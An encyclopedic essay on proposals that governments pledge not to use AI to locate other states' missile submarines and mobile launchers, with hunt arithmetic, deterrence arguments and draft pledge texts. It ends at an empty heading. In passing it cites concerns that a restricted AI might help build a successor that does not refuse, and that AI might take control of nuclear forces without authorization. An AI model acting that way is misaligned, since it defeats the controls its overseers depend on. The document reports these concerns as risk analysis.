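# Restraint on using AI to locate ballistic-missile submarines and mobile missile launchers

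## How nuclear forces survive by hiding

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The threat works only if some of those weapons would survive a disarming strike, an attack meant to destroy a country's nuclear forces before it can use them. The weapons that could survive and retaliate are called a second-strike force. Several nuclear-armed states protect this force largely by hiding it. They put missiles on submarines that stay submerged for months, or on trucks that move between hiding places. Applying artificial intelligence to the sensors that search for these vehicles might make them easier to find, and some analysts want governments to declare that they will not use it that way.

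An attacker could take away a rival's second strike in three ways, according to Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. It could destroy the whole arsenal at once, in what strategists call a "splendid first strike", disable the communications that carry a launch order, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever was left. Only the splendid first strike requires the attacker to know where every weapon is.

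A silo protects its missile with concrete, but it never moves, so an attacker already knows where it is. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, point out that one incoming missile with several separately aimed warheads can threaten up to ten silos. Leaders who expect to lose their silos have a reason to launch on warning, which means firing after they detect an attack but before it lands. Leaders with missiles at sea can wait, find out whether the warning was real, and still retaliate. This is the usual argument that submarines are stabilising, though Kristensen and Korda add that modern submarine missiles can have the opposite effect when a navy brings them close to another country's shores, because they arrive much sooner than missiles fired from another continent.

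### Submarines and mobile launchers

The first kind of hidden force is the ballistic-missile submarine, or SSBN, a nuclear-powered submarine that carries long-range nuclear missiles. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) gives typical dimensions of close to 170 metres by 13. Despite this size, SSBNs are hard to find because seawater blocks radar and nearly all other electromagnetic radiation. Sound is the main clue left, and the newest boats make very little of it. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine even collided in the Atlantic. American boats can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, while Russian and Chinese ones mostly stay in defended waters near home, known as bastions.

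The second kind is the mobile launcher, a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile. Crews hide it under netting, under bridges and in tunnels, and move it often. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that Russia has also stationed a laser called Peresvet with at least five of its mobile missile divisions, possibly to blind spy satellites. The United States has no mobile launchers because, according to Winter-Levy, Americans would not tolerate nuclear missiles on their roads.

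States rely on missile submarines and mobile launchers to very different degrees. Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026, shown below, use different totals for different countries. The total for the United States and Russia is deployed warheads, meaning those on missiles or at bases with operational forces. For France and China it is the whole military stockpile, and for Britain it is the warheads available for operations.

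| State | Warheads for submarines | Total | Share | Mobile launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 970 | 1,770 deployed | 55% | none |
| Russia | about 704 | 1,796 deployed | 39% | Yars and Topol-M missiles |
| Britain | 120 | 120 operational | 100% | none |
| France | 240 | 290 in stockpile | 83% | none |
| China | 72 | 620 in stockpile | 12% | about 288 warheads (46%) on DF-26, DF-31A/AG and DF-41 missiles |

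Russia's mobile share is hard to state because published estimates combine mobile and silo missiles of the same type. Kristensen and colleagues count 18 mobile Topol-M missiles, with one warhead each, and about 207 mobile and silo Yars missiles, with up to three each. China probably keeps most of its warheads in storage, away from the missiles, and may have had only about 34 on operational forces in January 2026. India may have begun occasionally sending out one submarine with about 12 warheads, and Israel may have about 10 warheads for cruise missiles on diesel-electric submarines. Pakistan and North Korea are still testing their sea-based weapons.

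Warheads assigned to submarines are also not always hidden. Stefanick assumes that satellites can see a submarine in port, in a repair yard or leaving on the surface. The United States has 14 missile submarines, of which eight to ten are on patrol at any time, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*. Britain has four and keeps one at sea, carrying about 40 warheads. On an ordinary day, two thirds of Britain's operational warheads are on boats that an enemy could probably locate by satellite.

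### The steps of a hunt

Destroying a hidden weapon takes six steps: search, detection, classification, localization, tracking and attack. Each can fail in its own way.

Search means bringing a sensor within range of the target. In Stefanick's example, ten American attack submarines (submarines built to hunt ships and other submarines) look for five missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres of sea, roughly the size of the Russian or the Chinese patrol areas. The hunters move at 10 kilometres an hour and hear everything within 10 kilometres, so each sweeps a strip 20 kilometres wide. They work in pairs, and each pair knows which fifth of the sea its target is in. If the target stays still, the pair finds it within the time *T* needed to sweep that whole area, about 63 days. A moving target can enter water the hunters have already swept, so the chance of having found it after a time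 *t* is roughly 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*). That chance never reaches 100%, and reaching 95% takes about three times *T*, or some 180 days. The example also favours the hunters by assuming that nobody is hunting them.

Detection means deciding whether a signal is present. A sensor in a noisy ocean makes thousands or millions of these decisions an hour, and it can miss a real target or raise a false alarm over noise. Because real targets are rare and noise is everywhere, even a small rate of false alarms soon overwhelms the operators. They then have to make the system less sensitive, which causes it to miss the faintest targets, which matter most here.

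The next step is classification, which means identifying what has been detected. At sea, it may be a missile submarine, an attack submarine, a natural phenomenon that sounds like a submarine, or a decoy playing a recording. On land, the searcher must tell a missile launcher from other large trucks and from dummies.

Localization turns the contact into a position precise enough to shoot at. Passive sonar, which only listens, gives the direction of a sound and at best a rough distance. On land, a good satellite image gives an exact position, but positions go out of date there as they do at sea. A submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres three hours after the last contact.

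Tracking keeps the estimate of a target's position current, either by following the target closely or by linking one contact to the next. A submarine that trails another by passive sonar needs to be quieter than its target and able to move faster without being heard. Stefanick judges that covert trailing over long periods is not reliable when the trailing submarine lacks both advantages. When a tracker relies on scattered contacts instead, false alarms can line up by chance into a plausible path that no submarine took.

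The last step is the attack. The weapon has to arrive while the target is still at its tracked location. In a disarming strike, all the weapons must also hit at nearly the same time, since the first explosion gives the other side a reason to fire its remaining weapons.

The target survives if any one of these steps fails. If a hunter had a 95% chance of completing each of the six steps, its chance of completing all of them against a single target would be about 74%.

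### Why one survivor matters

A disarming strike has to succeed against every target, not just one. Suppose a hunter has a 90% chance of finding each of ten submarines, independently of the others. The chance of finding all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so at least one escapes in 65% of cases. To have a 90% chance of finding the whole fleet, the hunter would need about a 99% chance of finding each boat. The same applies to Stefanick's search. After 180 days, each of the five boats has a 95% chance of having been heard at least once, but the chance that the hunters have heard all five is only 77%. Even then, hearing a boat once in six months is not enough to know where it is today.

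A single American missile submarine that escapes attack carries enough warheads to wreck a large country. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research and advocacy group in Washington, puts the average load at about 90. Winter-Levy speaks of as many as 200, which looks too high for today's American boats, since 20 missiles with a maximum of eight warheads each make 160. A government might still want to destroy nine boats out of ten, so that fewer warheads could hit its own territory. Strategists call that aim damage limitation, and it requires destroying fewer weapons than disarming the enemy does.

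Some states also get far more protection from this arithmetic than others. The United States has about ten boats at sea, but Britain has only one, so a hunter with a 0.9 chance of finding that boat has the same chance of finding everything Britain has hidden.

A larger weakness in the 35% figure is that it assumes the ten searches are independent. They would be close to independent if each boat's survival depended on local luck, such as the weather, the noise of passing ships or the captain's choice of course. But the results would be linked if the hunter found one method that worked on the whole class of submarine, such as a way to see wakes from orbit or detect a flaw in machinery that all ten boats share. Winter-Levy mentions another possibility, which is that AI could help an attacker break into the systems a navy uses to track and communicate with its own submarines. In the extreme case,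 a new method has a 90% chance of revealing all ten boats and a 10% chance of revealing none. Each boat still has a 90% chance of being found, but the chance of finding all ten rises from 35% to 90%.

So a fleet can be safe from an attacker who is very good at finding submarines one at a time, but vulnerable to one who makes a single breakthrough. The attacker's risk also changes. Instead of expecting to miss about one submarine, it must depend entirely on the method working, and if the method fails, the whole fleet survives to retaliate. Lalwani asks whether a president would simply believe an AI system that reported the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. Keeping more than one kind of hidden force also helps, because a method that detects submarine wakes can't find a truck in a tunnel. This gives some protection to Russia and China, which have both submarines and mobile launchers,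 but none to Britain, which has only submarines.

### Sensing and data fusion

AI could help find submarines and mobile launchers at two stages, sensing and data fusion. People who argue about "transparent oceans" often treat the two as one. Sensing collects physical traces of the target, such as sound in a hydrophone, a small distortion of the earth's magnetic field around a steel hull, a radar echo or a photograph. Data fusion combines reports from many sensors into one estimate of the target's location.

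In sensing, AI analyzes the output of a single instrument. It learns what a submarine's machinery sounds like over the noise of shipping and rain, or what a launcher looks like in a satellite image, and it picks out examples that a human analyst would miss or take weeks to reach. It cannot find a submarine that was too quiet or too far away for the instrument to record, or a launcher that no satellite was overhead to photograph.

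In sensor fusion, AI combines many weak clues. It estimates which of several thousand contacts come from the same object, predicts where that object will go next, and suggests where to point a sensor to check. Combining sensors can greatly reduce false alarms. If two sensors each give a false alarm once in a thousand looks, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same spot only once in a million. But requiring both sensors to agree also means missing more real targets. If each detects a real target 70% of the time, both will detect it only 49% of the time, so practical systems weigh the evidence from each sensor instead of requiring agreement.

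How well a fusion system works depends partly on what the sensors send it. Each sensor can process its own signals and transmit a short report with the time and position of each detection. Short reports fit through a narrow communication link, but they leave out signals too faint for a single sensor to detect reliably. The alternative is to send the raw recordings to a central computer, which can combine faint signals from several places before testing for a target. Stefanick notes that this usually works better against quiet targets but puts a far greater load on the communication network, which an enemy can jam. With either method, tracking software loses the real target above a certain density of false alarms, no matter how powerful the computer is.

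### What a declaratory pledge is

Declaratory policy is what a government publicly says it will or will not do with its forces. A unilateral declaratory pledge is a promise of this kind that one government makes without requiring other states to sign it or promise anything in return. For hidden nuclear forces, the government would pledge not to use AI to locate other states' missile submarines and mobile launchers. The pledge would not set up inspections, and the government could withdraw it with another statement.

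A treaty is negotiated and legally binding, and it usually sets out what each party must reveal and how it may leave. The New START treaty between Russia and the United States capped deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 on each side and required both to exchange data about them. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the central limits for a further year, but Washington rejected the offer. His offer kept the treaty's warhead limit, but the data exchange has ended, and Kristensen and colleagues expect confidence in outside estimates of the Russian arsenal to fall as a result.

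China has long promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, and repeated the promise in a November 2025 white paper. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that AI must not replace human judgment in the decision to launch nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) describes that understanding as nonbinding. It therefore falls between the two categories, because two governments took part but neither accepted a legal duty.

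A pledge can still have force without being legally binding. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States could reassure rivals about powerful AI, Patell and Guest (2026) define a commitment as a pledge to take or not take a future action, and call it credible when adversaries believe the state will keep it. Their standard example of "tying hands", which means arranging to be worse off if one later breaks one's word, is a public promise. Breaking such a promise damages a government's reputation at home and abroad, though governments sometimes decide to accept that damage. In 1992 the United States pledged not to develop a new nuclear sea-launched cruise missile. It is now developing one, which Kristensen and Korda call a direct violation of that pledge.

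## The case for a pledge

The case for a pledge rests on the safety of the country making it. A country that hunts for a rival's hidden nuclear weapons gives the rival reasons to change how it keeps, controls and fires them, and several of those changes make nuclear war more likely for both. A pledge would be worth making if it removed some of those reasons and did the country less harm than the war it helped to avoid. Most writers who describe this danger do not propose a pledge on hunting. They recommend something broader, such as restraint with all powerful AI, or narrower, such as human control over launch decisions.

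### How an exposed force behaves

Suppose two nuclear-armed states are in a crisis, and the leaders of one suspect that the other is tracking their submarines and mobile launchers. They lose little by waiting if they expect 90% of their hidden weapons to survive an attack. But if they expect only 10% to survive, they could lose nearly everything by waiting, and firing first starts to look like the less terrible choice. The leaders of the state doing the tracking can work this out too, so they have to fear an early attack, which gives them a reason to strike first. Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging weapons at the Pentagon until 2024, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that AI-based tracking could create this pressure both on land and at sea. Shanahan, a retired American general, calls the widespread use of AI to find and follow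 other states' nuclear forces "especially destabilizing".

A government that does not want to fire first can adopt launch on warning instead. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) names this as one way a state might try to preserve a second strike that it no longer trusts. But launch on warning makes false alarms far more dangerous. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack that did not exist. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the system.

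Leaders who fear that the opening attack will kill them or cut their communications may also delegate launch authority in advance. The Soviet Union developed a partly automatic version called Perimeter. Horowitz writes that, in most accounts, it would detect a nuclear attack, try to reach the General Staff, and pass launch authority to local commanders if nobody answered. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether the Soviet military ever fully deployed it. Delegation makes retaliation more certain, but it gives more people, or a machine, the chance to make a fatal mistake. Horowitz links delegation and launch on warning mainly to the growing speed of conventional war. The same reasoning applies to a navy that expects to lose its missile submarines within hours.

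A government that fears its weapons could be found can build more of them over several years. If it wants 50 warheads to survive an attack and expects half to survive, it needs 100. If it expects only a tenth to survive, it needs 500. The state searching for them then faces a larger arsenal than before it started looking. China shows how fast a state can expand its arsenal. The Arms Control Association, reporting Pentagon figures, says that new silos add 350 launchers to China's land-based force and that American intelligence agencies think China may have 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. Those figures do not show that fear of AI caused the expansion.

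The most extreme response is a preventive attack on the rival's AI programme, to stop the rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that the two leading AI powers, China and the United States, could strike each other's data centres, but both have nuclear weapons. It argues that they might accept the nuclear risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. It argues that this would be especially likely if the rival's best AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves, but concedes that an attack might not eliminate the programme.

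### Fear comes before capability

Governments may respond in these ways even if their rivals can't find any submarines or launchers. A submarine crew that detects no pursuer can't tell whether nobody is following or the pursuer is too quiet to detect. Governments therefore have to guess what a rival can do from its budgets, its trials and the progress of its technology. Since underestimating a rival could leave them without a deterrent, they have reason to assume the worst.

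Su and colleagues collect examples of this worry from three countries. In 2018, scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote that China and Russia increasingly feared that technology for tracking mobile launchers would threaten their ability to retaliate once it matured. In 2023, a committee of Britain's House of Lords acknowledged that AI could threaten second-strike forces and make an adversary more likely to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. In 2024, a report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, argued that the United States should build a road-mobile missile because AI and better sensors might expose its submarines.

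The Livermore proposal is the most telling of the three, because the United States has no mobile launchers and has long relied on its submarines. If fear of AI can lead people to argue for a new type of nuclear missile in the United States, it can do so in states with far fewer submarines. But these are the opinions of scholars, legislators and laboratory staff, and they do not establish that any government has changed its forces because of AI. A launch-on-warning posture depends on early-warning systems, and Su and colleagues say that nobody has yet tied AI directly to the ones that China, India and others are building.

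### The AI-gap argument

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) explains why a rival might fear a country with a large lead in AI even if that country's sensors are poor today. Pimpale, a policy researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that disarming strikes have been impractical mainly because they cost too much. An attacker would need enough satellites and underwater drones to track every submarine and launcher, enough accurate missiles to hit them all, and enough interceptors to stop whatever survived. The defender has only had to add a few more weapons to defeat each improvement. Strategists compare these costs using the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel a given amount of the other's spending.

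Pimpale suggests that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the design, testing and administrative work behind military hardware and cut its cost by a factor of ten. A country without such AI would still pay the old prices. It could build more submarines and launchers, but each might cost more than the sensors and weapons used to defeat it.

The estimate of a tenfold saving is less certain than the logic behind it. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research takes 28% to 48% of spending and administration another 21% to 22%. If AI made both free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing and purchased parts. Pimpale expects some savings there too, since a satellite component that sells for over $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware.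 Even a tenfold saving might not be enough for the attacker. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so cutting the interceptor's cost tenfold would only make the two equal.

The possibility that rivals might believe the forecast matters more to the case for a pledge. Pimpale expects that belief alone would lead them to build larger arsenals, rely more on launch on warning and target each other's AI and chip industries. It would also push them to act soon, because sabotaging an AI programme works only before the lead becomes overwhelming. Pimpale is pessimistic about a treaty because the leading country has no incentive to join one that benefits only the other side. Supporters of restraint reply that the leader also gains if it avoids a war.

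### Horowitz on confidence and caution

Horowitz adds a less obvious reason to leave a rival's deterrent alone. His main thesis is that the more confident a state is in its second strike, the less likely it is to use AI dangerously in its own nuclear forces. A secure state has little to gain from an early-warning system that nobody fully understands or a nuclear-armed submarine drone, but a state that expects to lose its weapons in the first hour of a war may decide that automation is worth the risk of an accident. Horowitz cites Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons as a possible example, and thinks that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would also be tempted. On this view, a state that makes a rival fear for its weapons may end up facing nuclear forces with more automation and less human control.

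A government that uses AI to search for enemy submarines and mobile launchers can also overestimate how well it works. Horowitz expects people to trust military AI too much at first, then too little, before their expectations become roughly accurate. During the early period, Horowitz warns, a belief in superior surveillance could make a military more willing to take risks in a crisis. Overconfidence in simpler machines has already killed people. In 2003, crews of American Patriot missile batteries relied on a system that misidentified friendly forces, and fired on their own side. A government that had never built a system for locating enemy submarines could not become overconfident in one.

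Horowitz presents these as predictions from theory, because militaries have barely begun to put modern AI into nuclear systems and there is almost no evidence to test them. He also doubts that AI will soon expose submarines or mobile launchers. His main recommendation is that states agree to keep a human in control of nuclear launches even if they use AI for "surveillance of the nuclear capabilities of other states", so it would not limit the use of AI to find submarines and launchers. He expects that insecure states might refuse even this, since automatic retaliation is most attractive to them. If so, those states may need reassurance about their submarines and launchers before they will agree to human control.

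### Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint*

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could make a promise of restraint believable. They write about powerful AI in general, meaning systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks, and do not discuss submarines or launchers. They start from the fear that such systems could give one country a "decisive strategic advantage", which would let it get its way in every contest and keep that position indefinitely. They are not sure that this is possible. But a rival might start a war to prevent it if the rival believed both that it was possible and that the United States would use the advantage to destroy the rival as a state, which Patell and Guest call "trampling". They use "restraint" to mean deciding not to threaten a rival's survival even after acquiring AI that would make doing so easy.

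Proponents of a pledge argue that it would benefit the United States and not just be a concession to adversaries, since a war with a major power would be extremely damaging even if the United States won. They cite as precedent the Cold War, when Washington at times designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the ability to win a nuclear war.

The promise is hard to believe for two reasons. AI could increase American power so much that penalties which look severe today would no longer matter. And even a rival that trusts today's president may not trust the next one, or may expect power to corrupt the current one.

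Patell and Guest compare four kinds of costly signal, which are actions that make a promise more believable because they carry a cost. Under "tying hands", a government incurs a cost only if it breaks its promise. It incurs sunk costs immediately and installment costs over time, whatever it does later. It also incurs reducible costs up front, but recovers some of them if it keeps its promise.

A simplified version of the model in their appendix shows why the differences matter. A rival can start a preventive war, in which each side loses *c*. If it holds back and the United States then dominates it, it loses a larger amount, *L*. An aggressive American government would gain *G* from domination but suffer a penalty *m* for breaking its promise, so it keeps the promise only if *m* is at least as large as *G*. A sunk cost does not help, because the government has already incurred it whether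 or not it attacks, and still gains *G* by attacking. An aggressive government would willingly accept that cost to appear restrained, then wait for a chance to attack.

Since *G* could be enormous, Patell and Guest conclude that reputational damage would probably not be enough to make such a government keep its word. Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a country that dominates all others has little to fear from their disapproval. But a promise can prevent a war even if the rival doubts it will be kept. A rival that puts the chance of domination at *p* should fight only when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. Suppose a war would do it a quarter as much harm as domination would. It would then fight if it thought domination more than 25% likely, so a promise that lowered its estimate from 30% to 20% would prevent the war. Patell and Guest therefore expect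 restraint to work best when rivals are unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it, and whether it would use it.

They also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make trampling impossible instead of only discouraging it. AI developers could remove dangerous capabilities from their systems, or train the systems to refuse certain requests. Neither method is reliable today, and a rival would have to confirm both that the known systems comply and that no secret ones exist. An AI that refused to design weapons might still produce research that others could turn into weapons, or help build a successor that does not refuse.

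For the near future, Patell and Guest recommend combining several weaker measures:

- Regular diplomacy would renew American assurances as governments change, though private assurances are cheap to give.
- AI companies could write respect for other states' sovereignty into the documents that specify how their models should behave.
- Chips could carry mechanisms that block certain uses. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes such mechanisms partly to assure states that a rival's AI will not undermine their nuclear deterrents, but the technology may need several years of development.
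- The Pentagon could stop hiding AI-derived weapons from most members of the congressional committees that oversee secret programmes, and Congress could require consultation before any first strike.

New rules for secret AI weapons could lead a rival to think that such weapons are close, and so provoke the race or war the rules were meant to prevent. A rival might also exploit the United States' wish to reassure it by making unreasonable demands.

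Their more speculative ideas go much further. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country that could seize them if Washington broke its promise. It could also build weapons that fire only in response to an attack, or systems that automatically disable important American assets after an American first strike. Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to agree to any of this today, and they are not sure it should. In the hardest case, where a rival is convinced that the United States will gain the advantage and wants to use it, they think only major policy efforts and technical breakthroughs might make restraint believable.

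Their model implies that a modest penalty may be enough to hold a government to a pledge on hunting while AI cannot find most of a rival's submarines, because the government would gain little by breaking its word. If someone discovered a method that revealed a whole fleet, the gain would be much larger and the same penalty would no longer be enough. A pledge is therefore easiest to believe if governments make it before the capability exists. An early pledge would also have time to influence which sensors and software a government pays for.

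### Five forms of pledge

The possible pledges below run from the weakest, which would forbid very little, to the strongest, which would forbid a great deal. Their wording is illustrative.

| Form | Draft text |
|---|---|
| No intent to disarm | "We do not intend to use AI to take away any state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack." |
| No trailing | "Our vessels, aircraft and drones will not continuously follow another state's ballistic-missile submarines or mobile nuclear launchers." |
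| No AI-assisted search in named areas | "We will not use AI to search for missile submarines or mobile nuclear launchers inside the areas listed in the annex." |
| No deployment of certain sensors | "We will not bring into service any satellite sensor designed to detect submerged submarines, or any seabed listening array within 500 kilometres of a listed submarine base." |
| No data fusion for this purpose | "We will not build, train or operate software that combines data from several sources to locate another state's missile submarines or mobile nuclear launchers." |

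A statement of intent does not limit capabilities, so a government could build a complete tracking system without contradicting it, and a later government could use that system. The draft also permits damage limitation, because a state that destroyed nine out of ten submarines could say it had left its enemy able to retaliate.

A promise not to trail would rule out the most threatening behaviour at sea, where a pursuer could attack within minutes. It would still allow software to link scattered contacts into a track without following the submarine. It would also be difficult for commanders, who may have to follow an unidentified submarine for some time before they know what kind it is. On land, somebody would have to decide whether a satellite network that photographs the same road every few minutes is following a truck "continuously".

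A pledge is clearer if it names the areas it covers. Patell and Guest observe that a geographical limit on a weapon is easier to agree on and harder to cheat than a ban on first strikes, because the weapon only has to determine its own location. However, a hunter could wait or listen just outside the boundary. Russia and China would also gain far more protection than the United States, because their submarines mostly stay near home while American submarines use the open ocean.

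A ban on sensors limits what a state can do, whatever it intends, but it does not cover better software for existing sensors or new, unlisted kinds of sensor. It also works poorly for mobile launchers, because the satellites that can photograph them have many other uses.

The promise not to fuse data would restrict the search most, because a state with many weak clues and no single good sensor has to combine them. It would still allow AI to search the recordings of one sensor at a time. A navy could keep the data and combine it later, or run nearly the same software against attack submarines, which the draft does not protect. Other states would also find it very hard to tell whether anyone was keeping the promise.

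None of the five drafts specifies whether it applies in wartime or when it ends. An end date would not necessarily defeat a pledge's purpose. Patell and Guest note that a rival may need reassurance only until it catches up or the balance of power changes in some other way.

### What governments have said

No government appears to have made or formally proposed any of these promises about AI, although ideas for protecting missile submarines from hunters go back to the Cold War. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, found that as of March 2025 there was no governance framework dedicated to AI and nuclear weapons, and that existing initiatives mostly concerned human control over nuclear decisions. The main statements since 2022 also mostly concern human control.

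| Date | Statement | Supporters | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Working paper for a nuclear treaty conference | United States, Britain, France | Human control over nuclear-use decisions; no mention of AI |
| November 2023 | Political Declaration on military AI | About 60 states, led by the United States | Military AI in general; no mention of nuclear weapons |
| September 2024 | Seoul "blueprint for action" | About 60 states, including the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan, but not China | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
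| November 2024 | Biden–Xi understanding | United States, China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| July 2026 | Rome Declaration | Nobel laureates and other participants, not governments | AI in nuclear command, control and launch systems |
| November 2026 | Trump–Xi understanding | United States, China | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI |

States have struggled to agree even on the principle of human control. An early draft of the Political Declaration included it for nuclear weapons, but the final text did not. Su and colleagues report that officials from states without nuclear weapons objected, partly because they feared the wording would make a human decision to use such weapons seem legitimate. China did not join the Seoul blueprint, according to GZERO Media (2024), but endorsed a similar principle with the United States two months later.

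The wording of the 2022 paper comes closest to covering the search for submarines and mobile launchers, since it promises human control over actions "critical to informing" a decision on nuclear use. A map of enemy submarines would inform such a decision, but a navy could comply by having an officer check the map. Human control does not protect hidden forces, because a president can personally order a disarming strike using AI-generated coordinates and still comply with every statement in the table.

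The two American-Chinese summits in the autumn of 2026 did not change this. Shortly before the leaders met in Washington in September, Kimball (2026), the director of the Arms Control Association, urged them in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* to open talks on nuclear risk and on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems. Kimball complained that even the principle of human control had no agreed definitions or means of enforcement. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes one result of the meeting, and The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs.

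Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said on television that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than the 2024 understanding because it also covers conventional weapons, and so perhaps the decision to sink a submarine, but it does not cover finding the submarine. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

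The Rome Declaration calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, according to the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026). The declaration also asks states to check whether AI could manipulate their nuclear forces or take control of them without authorization. Both proposals concern what AI might do inside a state's own nuclear system, but the AI an adversary uses to locate submarines and mobile launchers operates outside that system.

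Private organisations have come somewhat nearer. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), written with an Indian think tank, warns that a state might use nuclear weapons earlier, or build more of them, if it believed that AI had revealed all its weapons to an enemy. The framework includes a draft ban on "offensive" AI, with false data, cyberattacks and automatic pre-emptive strikes as examples. But the ban applies only to AI within nuclear command and communication systems, so it would still allow a separate system for tracking submarines.

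Su and colleagues do discuss the hunt itself. They suggest rules of conduct for provocative uses of military AI, modelled on the 1972 agreement by which the American and Soviet navies reduced dangerous encounters at sea. One activity they consider potentially destabilizing is a test, reported in December 2023, in which the United States, Britain and Australia used AI on sonar data to help track Chinese submarines. The rules would set procedures for such activities but not necessarily forbid them. Because missile submarines are so important to deterrence, they also want fewer undersea encounters and suggest talks on safe conduct for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Such rules could make encounters with missile submarines less dangerous without stopping navies from using AI to find them.

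## The case against a pledge

Critics of restraint disagree about what AI can do. Some expect submarines and mobile launchers to stay hidden even from AI, so a promise not to look for them would solve no problem. Others think that finding enemy weapons could save millions of lives in a nuclear war, and that no government should give up the chance. Still others doubt that a rival would believe the promise. These objections partly undercut each other, because a government loses little by promising not to look for weapons that nobody can find, and if the weapons can be found, the countries that own them have good reason to be afraid.

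### Would the weapons stay hidden anyway?

In their interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that AI will probably not make a disarming strike possible. They do not discuss a pledge, but if they are right, one would do little to protect hidden forces. Watching even part of an ocean would take an enormous number of underwater drones, and most drones cannot stay out for long or report covertly over long distances. Some sensors would have to go into waters the rival patrols, where its navy could sabotage them. Submarines are also getting quieter while shipping makes the oceans noisier. Winter-Levy cites Stefanick's judgment that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

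AI has a better chance of finding mobile launchers than submarines. Armies parade their launchers in public, which provides pictures for training recognition software. Winter-Levy thinks AI could shrink by orders of magnitude the area that an attacker must search and then bombard with nuclear weapons. But the launchers' owner can respond without AI as good as the attacker's. Lalwani points out that it can cheaply hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers, and move at night or under cloud. Crews can also drive faster. If a launcher doubles its speed, it could be anywhere in an area up to four times as large by the time a missile arrives.

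An attacker can test one sensor or one missile, but it can't rehearse destroying every submarine, launcher and silo at once. Governments also do not always use an advantage. Winter-Levy notes that the United States had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union did, but did not attack it.

Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation expects AI to help the side that is hiding. He thinks it could improve military deception and act as a "fog of war machine", according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. Some optimists think that even weapons an enemy can locate still deter, because a small chance of nuclear retaliation is enough to put an attacker off. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's defence research institute, NIDS, describes this reasoning.

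Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede that risks remain. Between the 1960s and the 1980s the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow straits, and Moscow was slow to adapt. The United States could gain a similar temporary advantage if AI improved faster than a rival could respond. The rival might not notice, because it could see new satellites or a new seabed network but not better software running on data that the United States already collects. The countermeasures are dangerous too, since launchers that drive faster have more accidents. Winter-Levy expects deterrence to survive, but in a costly and possibly frightening arms race.

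Supporters of restraint think those dangers justify a pledge, even if nobody could ever have found the rival's submarines. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the New START treaty for the United States, also rejects the optimistic forecast. In *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), she argues that sensors everywhere and the analysis of very large data sets may together let adversaries reliably detect submarines and mobile missiles.

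Linton Brooks, a former submarine commander and arms control negotiator, argued in 1993 that hunting missile submarines is not dangerous even when it works. An attacker could destroy a whole field of silos within minutes, but a navy would sink submarines one at a time over days or weeks, and no single loss would justify starting a nuclear war. Brooks also thought that peacetime patrols near Russian bases made the United States less likely to misread Russian movements in a crisis. His argument about gradual losses depends on a slow hunt and a fleet with submarines to spare. Britain usually has only one missile submarine on patrol, so a single sinking could eliminate its force at sea. AI that located a whole fleet at once would leave submarines as exposed to sudden destruction as silos are.

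### Limiting the damage if war comes

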